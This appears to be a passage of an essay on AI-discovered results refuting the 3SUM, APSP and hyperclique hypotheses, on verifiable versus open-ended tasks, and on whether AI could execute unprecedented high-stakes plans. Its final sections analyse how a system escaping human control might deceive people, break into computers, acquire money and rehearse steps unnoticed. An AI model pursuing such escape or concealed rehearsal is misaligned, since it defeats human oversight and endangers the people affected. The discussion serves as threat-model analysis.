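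*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with algorithms that run in n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 time. Claude discovered the central algorithm. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent reduces the number of steps for 3SUM by less than 2%, and the algorithm's enormous constants would outweigh that saving. The result matters because researchers had based many claims that other problems are hard on these hypotheses.

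Much of the approach was already known. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and shortest paths into a question about triangles in a network, which amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two matrices. They did this to argue that the triangle question was hard, but it also means that a faster method for the triangle question gives faster methods for both problems.

If the matrices have sizes N × D and D × N, their product has N² entries, and the algorithm needs at most N²/√D of them. Each entry takes about D multiplications, so for D = 100, computing the needed entries one by one would take about 10N² operations. The best earlier method would compute the whole product in roughly N² operations. Ignoring constants, the new algorithm takes N²/D^0.063, or about 0.75N². The theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, which is 10³⁶ in this example, so nobody will run it at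 that size.

The algorithm starts from a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity that Schönhage had found a year earlier. The identity computes two small matrix products at once. Applying it repeatedly creates a tree with the actual multiplications at the leaves. Strassen introduced this recursive approach in 1969.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams identify the new idea as visiting only the leaves that the needed entries depend on. This saves work because, with Schönhage's identity, each entry has just one leaf to itself and shares the others with many entries. The proof counts how often the path to a leaf takes each of the identity's two products and shows that about N²/D^(1/18) leaves are enough.

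Skipping unnecessary work is a very general strategy. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. The advance was finding an identity for which the strategy works and proving that it does. An unprecedented result can therefore consist largely of known techniques, though combining them here also required a new argument.

The paper gives less detail about how Claude reached the result. An Anthropic employee was using an internal model to investigate open problems in cryptography and asked it to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for the related problem. It wrote 16 million tokens with no human input, enough for a great deal of trial and error. The finished proof doesn't show whether the model recognised a familiar strategy early or reached it after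 thousands of failed attempts. The paper also doesn't report how the model did on the other open problems.

None of this affects whether the result is correct. Claude later wrote out the main theorems and all the earlier results they depend on in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The two human researchers simplified and extended the algorithm and added a version that answers questions about single entries as they arrive.

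*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes another hypothesis in the same field, about finding groups of points in which every subset of a given size is linked. The result came from a long chat with OpenAI's Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 then refined it. Fischer says both steps needed only minimal human input.

### Tasks without a reliable check

A reliable check makes rare successes useful. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of succeeding, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a checker will find. Without a checker, an attempt picked at random still has a 1% chance of being correct. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

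Performance on open-ended work has also risen fast. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

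So progress hasn't been limited to tasks that a program can mark. But the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, while the same Astra model scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. Freelance projects come with a written brief and a finished product that a person can inspect. Many important decisions have neither, and their results may take years to appear.

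A check that works during development can also fail in use. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It is much simpler than a language model, but with any model, a pattern that fits the available records may not hold where people rely on it. They won't know until they compare the model's predictions with what happens there.

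### High-stakes plans and opponents who adapt

The mathematical results refute the claim that a language model can only reproduce what people have already done. But they don't show that it could carry out a largely unprecedented plan in the world, where there is no proof checker and a failed attempt may have consequences.

People who worry about such plans can point out that most of the parts would be familiar. A system trying to escape human control might need to deceive people, break into computers and acquire money, and its training texts describe all of these at length. Only the target and the combination would be new, as with the 3SUM algorithm. The system could also practise many of the parts separately, on copies of software or in minor dealings with people, and get feedback. The people defending against it would have no precedent to learn from either.

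Sceptics can reply that the parts have to work together. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, works only 36% of the time if any single failure ruins it. If the system notices each failure and can retry that step once, the chance rises to 95%. Mathematics and computer games usually allow such retries, but a failed step against an opponent may alert them and let them block a second attempt.

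An opponent who adapts can also change which strategy suits the situation. The patrols in ARC-AGI-3 follow fixed rules, so a model that works them out can rely on them. People who discover a deception change their passwords, cut off access or start to lie in return. In the self-play experiments, practice carried over to mathematics only when the opponent kept improving too. This is some evidence that training can prepare a model for opponents who adapt, but the games were small and each had a clear winner.

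Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. The obstacles to such change could also slow a hostile plan that depends on many people and institutions. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to rely on a range of defences, with more emphasis on resilience, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the AI's goals. But a plan that mostly involves computers would meet fewer of the obstacles to change, and institutions that are slow to change may also be slow to respond to an attack.

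The two sides therefore disagree more about how much of such a plan a system could test unnoticed than about whether it could think of the plan. Skill at mathematics is weak evidence about the system's chances if a decisive step depends on how particular people will react and the system gets only one attempt. But if it can rehearse nearly every step in private, the lack of a precedent for the whole plan offers much less protection.
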